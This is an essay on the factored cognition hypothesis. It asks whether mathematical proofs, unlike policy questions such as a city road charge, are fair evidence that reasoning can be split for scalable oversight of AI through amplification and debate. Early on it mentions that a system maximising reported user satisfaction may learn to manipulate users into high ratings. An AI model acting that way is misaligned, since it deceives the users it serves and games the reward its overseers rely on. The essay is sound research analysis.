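# Is mathematics a fair test of whether reasoning can be decomposed?

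## The claim that reasoning decomposes, and why mathematics is cited for it

Decomposition means splitting a question into sub-questions, answering them separately and combining the answers. Everyone does some of it. For example, a builder pricing a house prices the roof and the walls separately and adds the results. The factored cognition hypothesis is the much stronger claim that people or machines can do complex reasoning quite generally by breaking it into small, mostly independent tasks that each need little context. Several plans for supervising advanced AI systems depend on this hypothesis. Its supporters often cite mathematics, where large results do rest on small ones, but critics answer that mathematics is a special case.

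Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on decomposing reasoning, explains the idea on its *Factored Cognition* project page with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time for many questions, but far too little for one about a branch of physics you have never studied. Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each get fifteen minutes of their own and whose answers reach you immediately. Then give every copy 100 assistants too. There are 10,000 assistants two levels down and a million three levels down. Each works for at most fifteen minutes, and none needs to know the original question. The hypothesis is roughly that such a tree of assistants could answer almost any question.

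Decomposition matters for AI because it may help people supervise AI systems. Developers train a system by showing it good answers or by judging the answers it gives, and both methods fail once a task is too large for a person to perform or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Developers usually reward something measurable instead, but the paper describes how a system that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided are called scalable oversight. If hard tasks can be split into pieces that a person can judge, then a person can supervise the reasoning piece by piece. Ought notes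 that supervision would otherwise cover only the final result.

### Amplification and debate

Iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and his co-authors, builds decomposition into training. A person H receives a question Q, thinks of a useful sub-question, and puts it to the current model X, which answers. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H answers Q. The developers then train X to predict what the whole team of H and several copies of X would have answered, and repeat the cycle with the slightly better X. At first X answers at random and H does all the work; later H mostly coordinates. Christiano calls the ideal that this process approximates HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". It is Ought's tree without a bottom level, in which a person can put questions to a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, and so on. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals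 with iterated amplification* (2018) states the method's underlying assumption that a person who sees a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components of it. Its example is the defence of a network, split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact.

Debate uses decomposition less visibly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks as the sole winner the one that said the most true and useful things. The full reason for an answer may be an enormous tree of arguments and counter-arguments, but the judge sees only one path through it. The two opponents choose that path by attacking each other's weakest points, and it ends at a claim small enough to judge. The proposal assumes that lying is harder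 than refuting a lie. It also needs a form of the factored cognition hypothesis, that a correct answer has a tree of supporting claims whose end points the judge can verify. Irving and colleagues connect debate to amplification through complexity theory. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question. It can be defined through adversarial games, which resemble debate, or through recursion, which resembles amplification. In theory, then, the two methods should be able to solve about the same range of problems, though the argument idealises the judge as an algorithm that makes no mistakes.

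### Why mathematics looks like evidence

Mathematicians have long worked in a similar way. They prove a theorem from lemmas, which are smaller, intermediate results. One person can prove a lemma without knowing what it is for, a second can check the proof, and a third can use the lemma without having read the proof.

Irving and colleagues imagine an extreme case: a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the exchange continues until they disagree about one inference. Alice cannot keep shifting her complaint to earlier steps, because she has committed to where the *first* mistake is. The judge may not understand all the terms in that last inference, but its logical form can still be simple enough to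 check. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they leave open whether real judges could do it.

Their counting example shows this more clearly. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts is also false, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half again. After about twenty rounds the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition and one test, the judge has in effect checked a claim about a million numbers.

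The first experiments on amplification used problems of the same kind. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five algorithmic tasks, each with a hard-coded way of splitting the question.

| Task | Question | How the question splits |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items? | Find where half the repetitions take it, then repeat from there (with one extra shuffle if *k* is odd) |
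| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Find the values of the two variables that define it, then look up the result |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first step of the route, ask for the distance from there, add one |
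| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask the same question about that point |

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, at about twice the computation per question. It never saw the correct answers to the full questions. Depending on the task, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that did the splitting, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that the training process is stable when a good decomposition is available. But because a program written for the purpose stood in for the human, the results give no evidence that such a decomposition is available for anything people care about. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can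 decompose interesting real world tasks". They chose the five tasks because they take little computation and are easy to score. EleutherAI, a research group that later tried decomposition with the language model GPT-3, picked arithmetic partly because examples are easy to generate. Mathematics is therefore prominent in this literature partly because it is convenient, and the features that make a problem easy to score may also make it easy to split.

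### Two questions to take apart

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to give in full. It uses two lemmas to show that any finite list of primes is missing at least one prime.

- **Lemma 1.** Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. (Take its smallest divisor greater than 1. If that divisor were not prime, it would have a smaller divisor of its own, which would also divide the original number.)
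- **Lemma 2.** No whole number greater than 1 divides both *N* and *N* + 1. (It would have to divide their difference, which is 1.)

Let *N* be the product of all the primes on the list. By Lemma 1, some prime *q* divides *N* + 1. If *q* were on the list, it would also divide *N*, which Lemma 2 rules out. So *q* is a prime missing from the list. Lemma 1 is needed because *N* + 1 may not itself be prime. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, it is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509.

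The other example is whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. This question also has an obvious split, in which one person works out what the charge would do to pollution, another what it would do to trade in the centre, and a third how it would affect poorer drivers. Suppose they find that the air would get cleaner, some shops would lose customers, and drivers on low incomes with no good bus route would pay a larger share of what they earn. To decide whether to bring in the charge, someone still has to judge how much lost trade and unfairness the cleaner air is worth. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. They split it into usefulness, cost and possible risks, subdivide each, and then note that combining the answers requires value judgments. A judgment-laden question is one whose answer depends on weighing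 considerations without an agreed rule for weighing them.

### The objection

Mathematics helps with decomposition by supplying precise statements, explicit dependencies and mechanical verification. Precise statements make sub-questions self-contained, meaning that someone who does not know the larger question can answer them correctly. A student who has never heard of Euclid can prove Lemma 2 as it stands, whereas the person asked about "trade in the centre" has to guess whose trade is meant and over how many years. Explicit dependencies help with recombination, the step that turns the answers to the sub-questions into an answer to the whole question. In Euclid's proof, the final argument uses Lemma 1 in one place and Lemma 2 in another, and a reader can see that it uses nothing else. Mechanical verification, which is checking by a fixed procedure that needs no judgment at any step, catches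 a false lemma before anyone builds on it. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by a stated rule.

The objection to citing mathematics then runs as follows.

1. Decomposition succeeds only where people can take over a part without knowing the whole, where someone can combine the answers correctly, and where checking keeps errors from spreading.
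2. In mathematics, precise statements let people take over parts, explicit dependencies let them combine answers, and mechanical verification keeps errors from spreading.
3. Questions of policy, of ethics and of alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) mostly lack precise statements, explicit dependencies and mechanical verification.
4. Nothing else available in those fields does the same work well enough.
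5. Therefore the success of decomposition in mathematics gives little reason to expect it to succeed in those fields.

Irving and colleagues had already granted a good part of premise 3. They worry that a debate can handle many lines of evidence perfectly when these combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not do so in general. Addition is enough to combine the parts of the prime count, but not those of the city's decision. They also note that human reasoning routinely relies on complex concepts that nobody can yet formalise.

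Premise 1 may be stronger than necessary. Amplification needs only a team that does better than one copy of the model alone, whether or not the problem splits cleanly. Christiano and colleagues say that even a 10% improvement would give a useful training signal. But the gains must continue round after round, and errors in the answers to subquestions carry into the answers built on them. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each right answer depended on several right answers to subquestions.

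The argument depends most on premise 4. Christiano and colleagues in effect deny it when they point out that human organisations often outperform individuals in many domains, despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a model would not have. This is evidence from outside mathematics, but it supports a weaker claim than the factored cognition hypothesis. Colleagues in a firm or a ministry share years of background and can ask each other what a question was meant to cover, so their success shows that divided work can succeed among people who know a great deal about the whole.

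### The finished argument and the search for it

The claim that reasoning decomposes can mean two things. It can mean that a finished argument can be split into parts, each of which someone with little context could check, or that people who each worked on one part with little context could have found the argument. Euclid's proof is a clear example of the first, but it gives little evidence about whether the second is true. Anyone can prove Lemma 2 in a minute once asked to. But it's hard to see from the theorem that the lemma is needed, because the idea that makes it useful, multiplying the primes together and adding one, appears nowhere in the question. A manager might instead have asked assistants to find a formula for the next prime, which looks like a sensible sub-question but would have produced very little.

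Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that textbooks contain advanced proofs without the thinking that produced them. In their notation, a question *q* leads to a series of unrecorded thoughts *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, and then to the written steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and the answer. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given a finite set of points, no three on a straight line, a line turns about one point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Contestants had to show that some starting point and line make every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution begins with a line that has about half the points on each side. It takes a few sentences and no advanced theory, yet only a handful of contestants found it. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools that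 led nowhere. It is hard to see why the opening move is useful until one has the rest of the argument.

The essay *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells an anecdote with the same structure about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find that house and *n*. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and a schoolchild can check that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved every version of the puzzle. No one knows whether a tree of people with fifteen minutes each could have produced it.

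Thinking that goes unrecorded may still be divisible. Mathematicians clearly ask themselves sub-questions while they search. But the next question tends to depend on how the last one turned out, including when it led to a dead end, and separate workers would lack that context.

The difference matters more for amplification than for debate. In a debate, the AI systems may find their arguments however they like, and the judge only needs the finished argument to be decomposable. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, because it can work even where good sub-questions are too hard for any human to think of. In the basic form of amplification, a person, or a model trained to imitate one, has to come up with the sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues stress that the trained model may end up solving problems in a quite different, holistic way. Its training targets still come,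 however, from what the person managed to split. A library of published proofs is therefore better evidence for debate than for amplification.

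## Precise statements: handing over a sub-question without its context

Decomposition means handing part of the work to someone else, whether people are looking for an argument or checking a finished one. In mathematics, the asker writes down a lemma, a stranger proves it without knowing its purpose, and the asker uses it without reading the proof. For example, Lemma 2 of Euclid's argument is that no whole number greater than 1 divides both *N* and *N* + 1. The asker needs only a student's report that this is true, and would not have to change her own argument if the student later found a different proof.

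The statement gives the student everything needed to answer, since "whole number", "greater than" and "divides" mean the same thing to anyone who knows arithmetic. It also contains everything the asker will rely on later. Trying to prove the statement usually exposes any mistake in it. If the asker forgot to write "greater than 1", the lemma would be false, because 1 divides every number, and the student would discover this while attempting the proof.

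### What a lemma hides

Someone can make progress on a chess position by thinking about it for an hour or by settling whether moving the bishop to e5 is any good, but most people would call only the second solving a sub-question. One way to explain the difference is by the length of the answer, counting only what the larger problem needs from it. The hour may produce dozens of half-formed ideas about possible moves, which nobody could pass on briefly. The bishop question may take twenty minutes to settle, but its answer can still be as short as "no, that loses". On this account, a good decomposition keeps as much of the complexity as possible within sub-questions that have short answers.

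Programmers rely on the same effect. Suppose three teams write a program of 900,000 lines, each taking a part of 300,000 lines, and the parts exchange information only in a few well-specified ways. Each team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines. But if the parts depend on each other's inner workings, every team has to understand far more than its own share. A lemma's statement is like the specification of one part, because other people can use it without reading the proof, which may run to fifty pages.

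Large projects in Lean, a proof assistant, put this into practice. The organisers write a blueprint, which is a very detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language, and volunteers translate single lemmas into code that Lean can check. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Terence Tao (2023) reports that many contributors to one such project in additive combinatorics worked on one small task without necessarily understanding the whole proof, and some did not work in or near the field. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project. Carleson's theorem is a famously difficult result about when a sum of waves adds up to the function it is supposed to represent. The blueprint for a generalisation of it had 179 lemmas. A non-expert could read any one of them, together with the definitions and lemmas it cited,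 and know enough to formalise it. The blueprint usually did not explain how the lemma fitted into the rest of the proof.

These are real hand-overs to strangers, but people who understood the whole proof had to do a great deal of preparation first. The original proof behind the Carleson project was 30 pages long and careful, but it left out arguments that specialists find routine. After a very brief attempt to formalise it directly, the organisers realised that they needed the blueprint. One of them, Floris van Doorn, then wrote most of the lemma statements in Lean, so that volunteers mainly had to supply proofs. In the discussion that Tao opened, van Doorn had already remarked that it is not easy to write a proof in enough detail for an outsider to formalise one lemma without knowing its context. Tao spent most of his time organising the blueprint and coordinating people, and wrote only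 about 5% of the code. A mathematics paper for experts relies on shared background much as a memo between colleagues does, and mathematicians can remove that reliance only with effort.

They also make mistakes while doing so. According to Becker and colleagues, most of the flaws found were introduced when the original paper's authors wrote out its details. Volunteers could usually fix them on their own, for example by adding a missing assumption, but some repairs took experts with a deep understanding of the overall strategy. The proof of one lemma relied on two regions overlapping, which the assumptions did not guarantee. The repair was to assume a further overlap, which made the lemma weaker. Whether that was allowed depended on how the larger proof used the lemma, which the person proving it had no reason to know. The lemma was used only once, and the new assumption held there.

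Lean can also help the asker find the right sub-question. Chow, Liao and Qin (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, describe a project on a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, in which language-model agents did much of the proving. When a proof needed a result that nobody had yet formalised, they drafted the proof with a gap in it. Lean then displayed the exact proposition that would fill the gap, and this became the next task for a worker. This avoided asking for more than the larger proof needed, such as an estimate that holds at every point when only an average is available. No program can display the missing sub-question in a case for a road charge.

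### Is the burden on poorer drivers acceptable?

Suppose the official in charge of the city's decision tries the same three steps. She writes down "Is the burden on poorer drivers acceptable?" and gives it to a capable stranger who knows nothing about the plan. The stranger has to ask who counts as poor, and whether that includes people who live outside the city and drive in. He also has to ask whether the burden is only the money, or also the extra hour on the bus for someone who stops driving. And he needs to know the alternative, because if the city would otherwise raise the money by taxing fuel, poorer drivers would pay under either plan.

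The official could answer all of this by writing a longer question, but "acceptable" is harder to define. A burden might be acceptable if it cut childhood asthma in the centre by a third, but not if it made no measurable difference to the air. It might also be acceptable if the city spent the revenue on buses to the outer estates. To judge, the stranger needs the findings on pollution, a list of what else the city could do, and some idea of how the official weighs health against fairness. Making the sub-question self-contained would therefore mean handing over nearly the whole decision.

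The stranger's answer is also hard to use without context. Suppose the stranger replies "yes". That answer hides a lot of complexity, and the official cannot use it unless she knows what the stranger weighed against what. If she would have weighed things differently, she needs the reasoning as well as the answer. With Lemma 2, by contrast, two people who both understand the question cannot both be right if they give different answers.

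Some policy sub-questions can be handed over with little context. "How many households in the lowest fifth of incomes own a car and live more than 500 metres from a bus stop?" is almost as easy to hand over as a lemma, once someone has said which year and which map to use. The official could delegate a dozen questions like this and get useful numbers back, but she would still have to decide whether the burden was acceptable.

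Even plain factual statements lose some of their meaning when people take them out of context. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the task of rewriting a sentence so that readers can interpret it out of context, while preserving its meaning. Often a few added words are enough. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (2024), the claim that all taxes are due by April 15 needs only "in the US". But the rewriting method in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) has a separate label for sentences that cannot stand alone at all.

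It is also hard to know in advance which context matters. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a claim about what one John Smith thinks of government regulation. A fact-checking system might find that he opposed regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though he had been talking about electric vehicles on a particular podcast and the evidence did not contradict what he said there. The missing context became apparent only after the check. But if a claim includes every detail just in case, a checker who rejects it may not be able to say which part was wrong. *Molecular Facts* reports that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewrites added too much. That is low for a single sentence, but a short biography can contain dozens of claims, so some of them could be overloaded.

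### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could judge an argument about ordinary prose when each saw only one step. An expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. The expert then built a tree of evidence for the claim. In a two-level tree, several subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

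The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Of these judgments, 1,552 were about the 207 steps of the two-level trees.

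Judges who saw only the main claim, with no evidence, did no better than chance. With two-level trees, Ought accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, so its precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) was 0.91. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so its recall (the share of true claims accepted) was only 0.42. Overall it classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with the 51% it would have got by rejecting every claim.

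A step passed if a certain percentile of the judges' estimates for it exceeded a certain threshold. Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, to give the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the percentile and threshold mattered a great deal.

| Trees | A step passed if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level (quotations only) | the 30th percentile was above 69% (fitted) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
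| Two levels | the 1st percentile was above 23% (fitted) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Two levels | the 25th percentile was above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Two levels | the median was above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With so few judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so the best result came from a rule under which one very doubtful judge could cause a whole tree to be rejected. The two less favourable settings look at least as natural as the fitted one, and their accuracy was not far above that of rejecting everything. The hypothesis also depends on further splitting being useful, but the results do not show that two levels work better than one.

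To study the errors, Ought examined nine false claims accepted and twelve true claims rejected under a more lenient rule. In one tree, the false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The tree included Ebert's descriptions of the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and of the film as "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words may well think the activists are teenagers. Ebert meant adults in their twenties who behave like children, and his review mentions that one of them has finished college. But no short quotation made this clear, and the second expert could reply only with quotations totaling about 200 characters, from a review that might have 5,000.

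Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. Let *S* be a false claim, *q* a quotation and *t* the full text. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The judge who thinks the claim is probably true has judged the quotation correctly, but the rest of the review reverses the conclusion. In mathematics, by contrast, a lemma that follows from its assumptions still follows when someone adds further facts, a property that logicians call monotonicity. The student who proves Lemma 2 can safely ignore the rest of Euclid's argument, because nothing in it could make the lemma false. Someone who reasons from evidence has no such guarantee, however careful they are. That guarantee seems to be the main thing that people who work apart gain from a precise statement with a proof.

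Other errors came from missing evidence. One tree claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited the film was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about the spread of the film's artistic take on history. Judges overlooked the gap between the subclaims and the claim, and the second expert could not point it out, because no quotation could show that something was absent. Judges failed to notice missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that Ought accepted. The same kind of gap would stop Euclid's proof, because its last line would not follow from the two lemmas.

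The most common problem among the rejected true claims was indirect or ambiguous evidence. A reviewer may suggest over a whole paragraph that a film is good without praising it in any one sentence, and a few short quotations will not convey this. In five cases it was unclear whether the claim was true. In three, the claim's wording was ambiguous or poorly defined.

It is difficult to say how much of the failure was due to the subject, because Ought did not give the same judges arguments about mathematics. Poor instructions and the tight limit on quotations may explain part of it. Ought suggested arithmetic as a simpler task to start with next time. The design also made the task easier in ways that do not apply to a city's decision. The person who wrote a claim also built its tree, worked for Ought, and had instructions to choose claims that suited two-level trees. The claims were close to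 the text, and an expert who read the whole review was nearly certain of the answer.

### Would larger trees help?

Ought thought they would, arguing that deeper trees could lay out indirect evidence more fully and break difficult steps into simpler ones. It also wanted to let the second expert reply with claims of their own, train judges better, and have several people review each main claim before anyone built a tree for it. It had not tried any of these changes and wrote that it could not be confident they would work.

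The reply "one of these people is a college graduate" would probably have been enough to refute the claim about high-school activists. But choosing that reply would require having read the whole review. In debate, the opposing AI system would have an incentive to find it, but in amplification, the person who asks the sub-question often does not yet know which fact is important. Under Ought's rule, every further step also adds another place where a true claim can fail.

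### Replacing a vague question with a precise one

Another reply is that people can make vague questions precise by defining their terms. The official might define a charge as acceptable if no low-income household spends more than 3% of its income on it. A stranger with the right data can then work out the answer, and the official can use it without knowing how he got it.

However, the definition may have changed the question. A cleaner who earns £22,000 a year and drives into the centre on 220 days would pay £1,100 at £5 a day. That is 5% of her income, above the 3% limit, so the charge is unacceptable. If the city raised it to £20, driving to work would cost her £4,400 a year, and she might give up the job and pay nothing. If everyone in her position did the same, no poor household would pay more than 3%, and the charge would become acceptable. The stranger would be correct about what poorer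 people pay, but the official wanted to know whether the charge treats them badly.

She can repair the definition by counting lost wages. Then someone points out drivers who keep their jobs but no longer visit their parents, and she repairs it again. Each repair draws on the understanding of "acceptable" that the definition was supposed to replace. The repaired definition may still be much better than the vague word, and other people can see and dispute the 3%, which they couldn't do with an unspoken standard. But most of the judgment now goes into choosing the definition, and someone who understands the whole decision still has to do that.

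Mathematicians face a milder version of this problem. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) notes that a mathematical concept always has several possible formal definitions, so a team has to settle on one early. Chow and colleagues warn that Lean can certify a proof without detecting that it proves the wrong statement. In their workflow, some agents therefore try to show that a proposed statement is false, empty or wrong in scope, and the human authors remain responsible for what it means.

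Mathematicians can also test a definition by proving familiar facts about the new object or, in the best case, by proving that nothing else fits the description. Becker and colleagues derived the classical theorem, which is easy to state, from their general one, and took this as some evidence that they had stated the general one correctly. They also put every definition and statement that the main results depend on into a 170-line file, in a project of about 35,600 lines, so that a reader can check them by eye. The official can similarly test her definition on cases like the cleaner's, where most people agree, but she needs it most for cases where people disagree.

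### Sub-questions in one person's head

There is also an argument that precision matters less than this suggests, because people think about loosely defined matters by asking themselves sub-questions all the time. Someone who wants a good birthday present for a friend asks what her hobbies are, what she has complained about lately, and what she would never buy for herself. No one has defined "a good present", and the answers don't determine one in the way that 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 determine 12 × 17. But each answer narrows the choice, and most people find something. If ordinary thought about vague matters already works by decomposition, then vagueness doesn't prevent it.

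This is a fair point against the idea that only mathematics divides into sub-questions, but it is weaker evidence that the work can be divided among strangers. "What are her hobbies?" works as a question to oneself because the person who answers already knows that it concerns a present, that the budget is £30, and that the friend owns three tents. A stranger might truthfully answer "camping". To give a more useful answer, he needs all of that in writing, and he has to write down whatever he learns. A person thinking alone can also change the question halfway through without explaining to anyone why the old one was wrong. So showing that thinking has parts is not enough to support the hypothesis, which also requires that the parts can be written down well enough for someone else to work on them.

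### The helper who has left the room

Some sceptics of factored cognition think the main loss is what helpers never get the chance to say. They compare understanding to a meeting where most people stay silent until someone proposes something that one of them has already tried, and that person speaks up. A programmer may go by the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule is not quite true, but it does little harm because the programmer remembers the exceptions when a file path or a window on the screen is involved. In factored cognition, each helper gives a report and leaves, so the helper can't speak up if the discussion later turns to something they know about.

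The official's decision could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose the person who studies trade in the centre hears from shopkeepers that their night cleaners all drive, because the last bus leaves at midnight. Since her question was about trade, she gives a brief, correct answer that leaves out the cleaners. The person who studies poorer drivers works from the daytime timetable and reports that most of them could take the bus. Both have done their jobs well, but the official never learns that the cleaners drive because there is no bus after midnight, which is the fact that connects the two answers.

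A lemma protects against this because it lists its exceptions as assumptions. Anyone who uses Lemma 2 later can check that the number in question is greater than 1, without having to remember an unwritten warning. But this protection depends on the list being complete, and in the Carleson project some of the lists were incomplete. Volunteers could raise problems in a public chat, where other contributors or the Bonn specialists in the field helped to clarify the proof, and in a few cases the organisers changed the statement of a lemma as a result. So even in the clearest mathematical example of people working without knowing the whole proof, they could still consult people who knew it.

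In a tree of assistants, each helper could similarly end its report with anything else that seemed worth mentioning, though the asker would then have longer answers to read. This would help in some cases. But the person who studied trade came across hundreds of facts that no one had asked about, and she would have needed to know what the official was trying to decide in order to see that the midnight bus was the one to pass on.

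## Explicit dependencies: putting the answers back together

Suppose every helper has answered correctly, and the one who studied trade did pass on the fact about the midnight bus. The official now has three reports, on pollution, trade and poorer drivers, but she still has to combine them into a yes or a no. This step is called recombination. In Euclid's proof it takes a few sentences, which a student who has proved neither lemma can check in a minute.

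### A proof as a graph

A diagram of points connected by arrows, called a directed graph, can represent a proof. Each point is a statement, and arrows run from it to the statements its proof uses. In Euclid's proof, arrows run from the theorem to Lemmas 1 and 2, and from the lemmas to basic facts about division. The arrows never form a loop, since a statement that rested on itself, even indirectly, would have no support. A reader can therefore list the statements so that each comes after everything it uses. If the basic facts are true and every step is valid, the reader can go down the list and conclude that each statement in turn is true, ending with the theorem.

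Logic then settles how the parts go together. Someone who wants to derive a theorem *T* from lemmas *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ has to show only that

if *L*₁ and *L*₂ and … and *L*ₙ, then *T*.

The claim that the lemmas together imply the theorem is also a statement to prove, and people can check it just as they check a lemma. Nobody has to decide how much Lemma 1 matters compared with Lemma 2. In the Carleson project, the organisers listed in the blueprint which results each lemma used, so they had settled how the results fit together before volunteers filled in the proofs.

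The arrows also show what an error would affect. If Lemma 2 were false, every statement with a chain of arrows leading to it would lose its proof, but Lemma 1 would be unaffected. A graph also shows when two results depend on the same thing. Suppose the helpers who studied pollution and poorer drivers both took their forecasts of car trips from one traffic model. The official may think she has two independent findings, but if the model is wrong, both may be wrong. Assessors of an AI system's safety can make the same mistake when several reassuring tests share an assumption. The official could ask each helper for a list of sources, though a report can be useful even if that list is incomplete, unlike a proof, which needs all its premises.

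Because of monotonicity, the student could safely prove Lemma 2 in isolation, and the person who combines the lemmas into the theorem never has to ask whether there is another relevant fact that no one looked into. The official, however, does have to ask this, and none of her three helpers can answer it.

### Conclusions that a new fact can cancel

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but further information can remove that support. Suppose the helper who studied pollution reports that the air in a neighbouring city became 12% cleaner in the year after it introduced a charge. That is a good reason to expect cleaner air here. But it is a weaker reason if a large incinerator upwind of that city closed in the same year, because the closure could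 explain the improvement.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a report from another city where the air got worse after a charge. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. The incinerator is an undercutting defeater. It does not suggest that charges fail to clean the air, and the figure of 12% is still correct. The helper made no mistake, so checking the report line by line would not help. The error would arise only when the official combined the report with her other information, or if she didn't combine them.

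In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin used examples of this kind to argue that formal proof is a poor model for most argument. Logicians since Aristotle had usually set out arguments as two premises and a conclusion, which Toulmin thought was too simple because it grouped together statements with different functions. He separated the claim from the data, the facts offered in its support, and from the warrant, a general rule that permits the step from such data to such a claim. In his example, the claim that Harry is a British subject is supported by the datum that he was born in Bermuda and the warrant that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Warrants differ in strength, so an argument may also need a qualifier, such as "presumably", and a list of exceptions, which Toulmin called conditions of rebuttal. For instance, Harry might have since become a citizen of another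 country.

Toulmin recommended the law as a better model. In court, people make claims, testify about events, interpret statutes, and argue that special facts make a case an exception to the rule, and each bears on the verdict in a different way. In Toulmin's terms, a proof is the special case in which the qualifier is always "necessarily" and there are no exceptions to list. This makes proofs easy to recombine, so the ease with which mathematicians recombine lemmas is weak evidence of how hard it is to recombine arguments with other kinds of warrant.

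One could try to turn a defeasible argument into a proof by writing all the exceptions into its premises. The official's premise would then be that a charge cleans the air unless an incinerator closes, or the wind changes, or drivers take a longer route around the centre, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to doing this with scientific laws that have exceptions: the statements would become extremely cumbersome, and we know there are exceptions we have not met and may not be able to imagine. In practice people assume that nothing else is interfering. The official would be making that assumption about the whole decision, and it does not belong to any one sub-question.

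Still, courts reach decisions by defeasible argument, and they divide the work. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that judges must allow for exceptional circumstances, such as those that defeat a claim that a contract exists even though the usual definition is met. A judge does this with an incomplete set of facts, those the two sides present. Each side has a reason to look for whatever would defeat the other's case. So does the opponent in an AI debate, and in amplification a person could add the sub-question "What would make this evidence misleading?" Defeasibility therefore doesn't rule out decomposition, but someone has to look for defeaters with the whole argument in view. A court stops looking when the hearing ends, even though there may be more to find.

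### Considerations that change sides

The official might accept that risk and combine her reports by scoring. She would give each consideration a score, positive if it favours the charge and negative if it does not, and add up the scores. Each helper could then supply one score. This is the closest that a question requiring judgment comes to the simple addition in the prime count.

Some moral theories seem to allow for part of this. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that a few kinds of consideration, such as having promised to do something, always count in favour of an act, though others may outweigh them. But as Jonathan Dancy notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, such principles specify each contribution separately, and we must work out for ourselves how they add up. Even with Ross's complete list, the official would know which way each consideration pointed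 but would have no rule for combining them.

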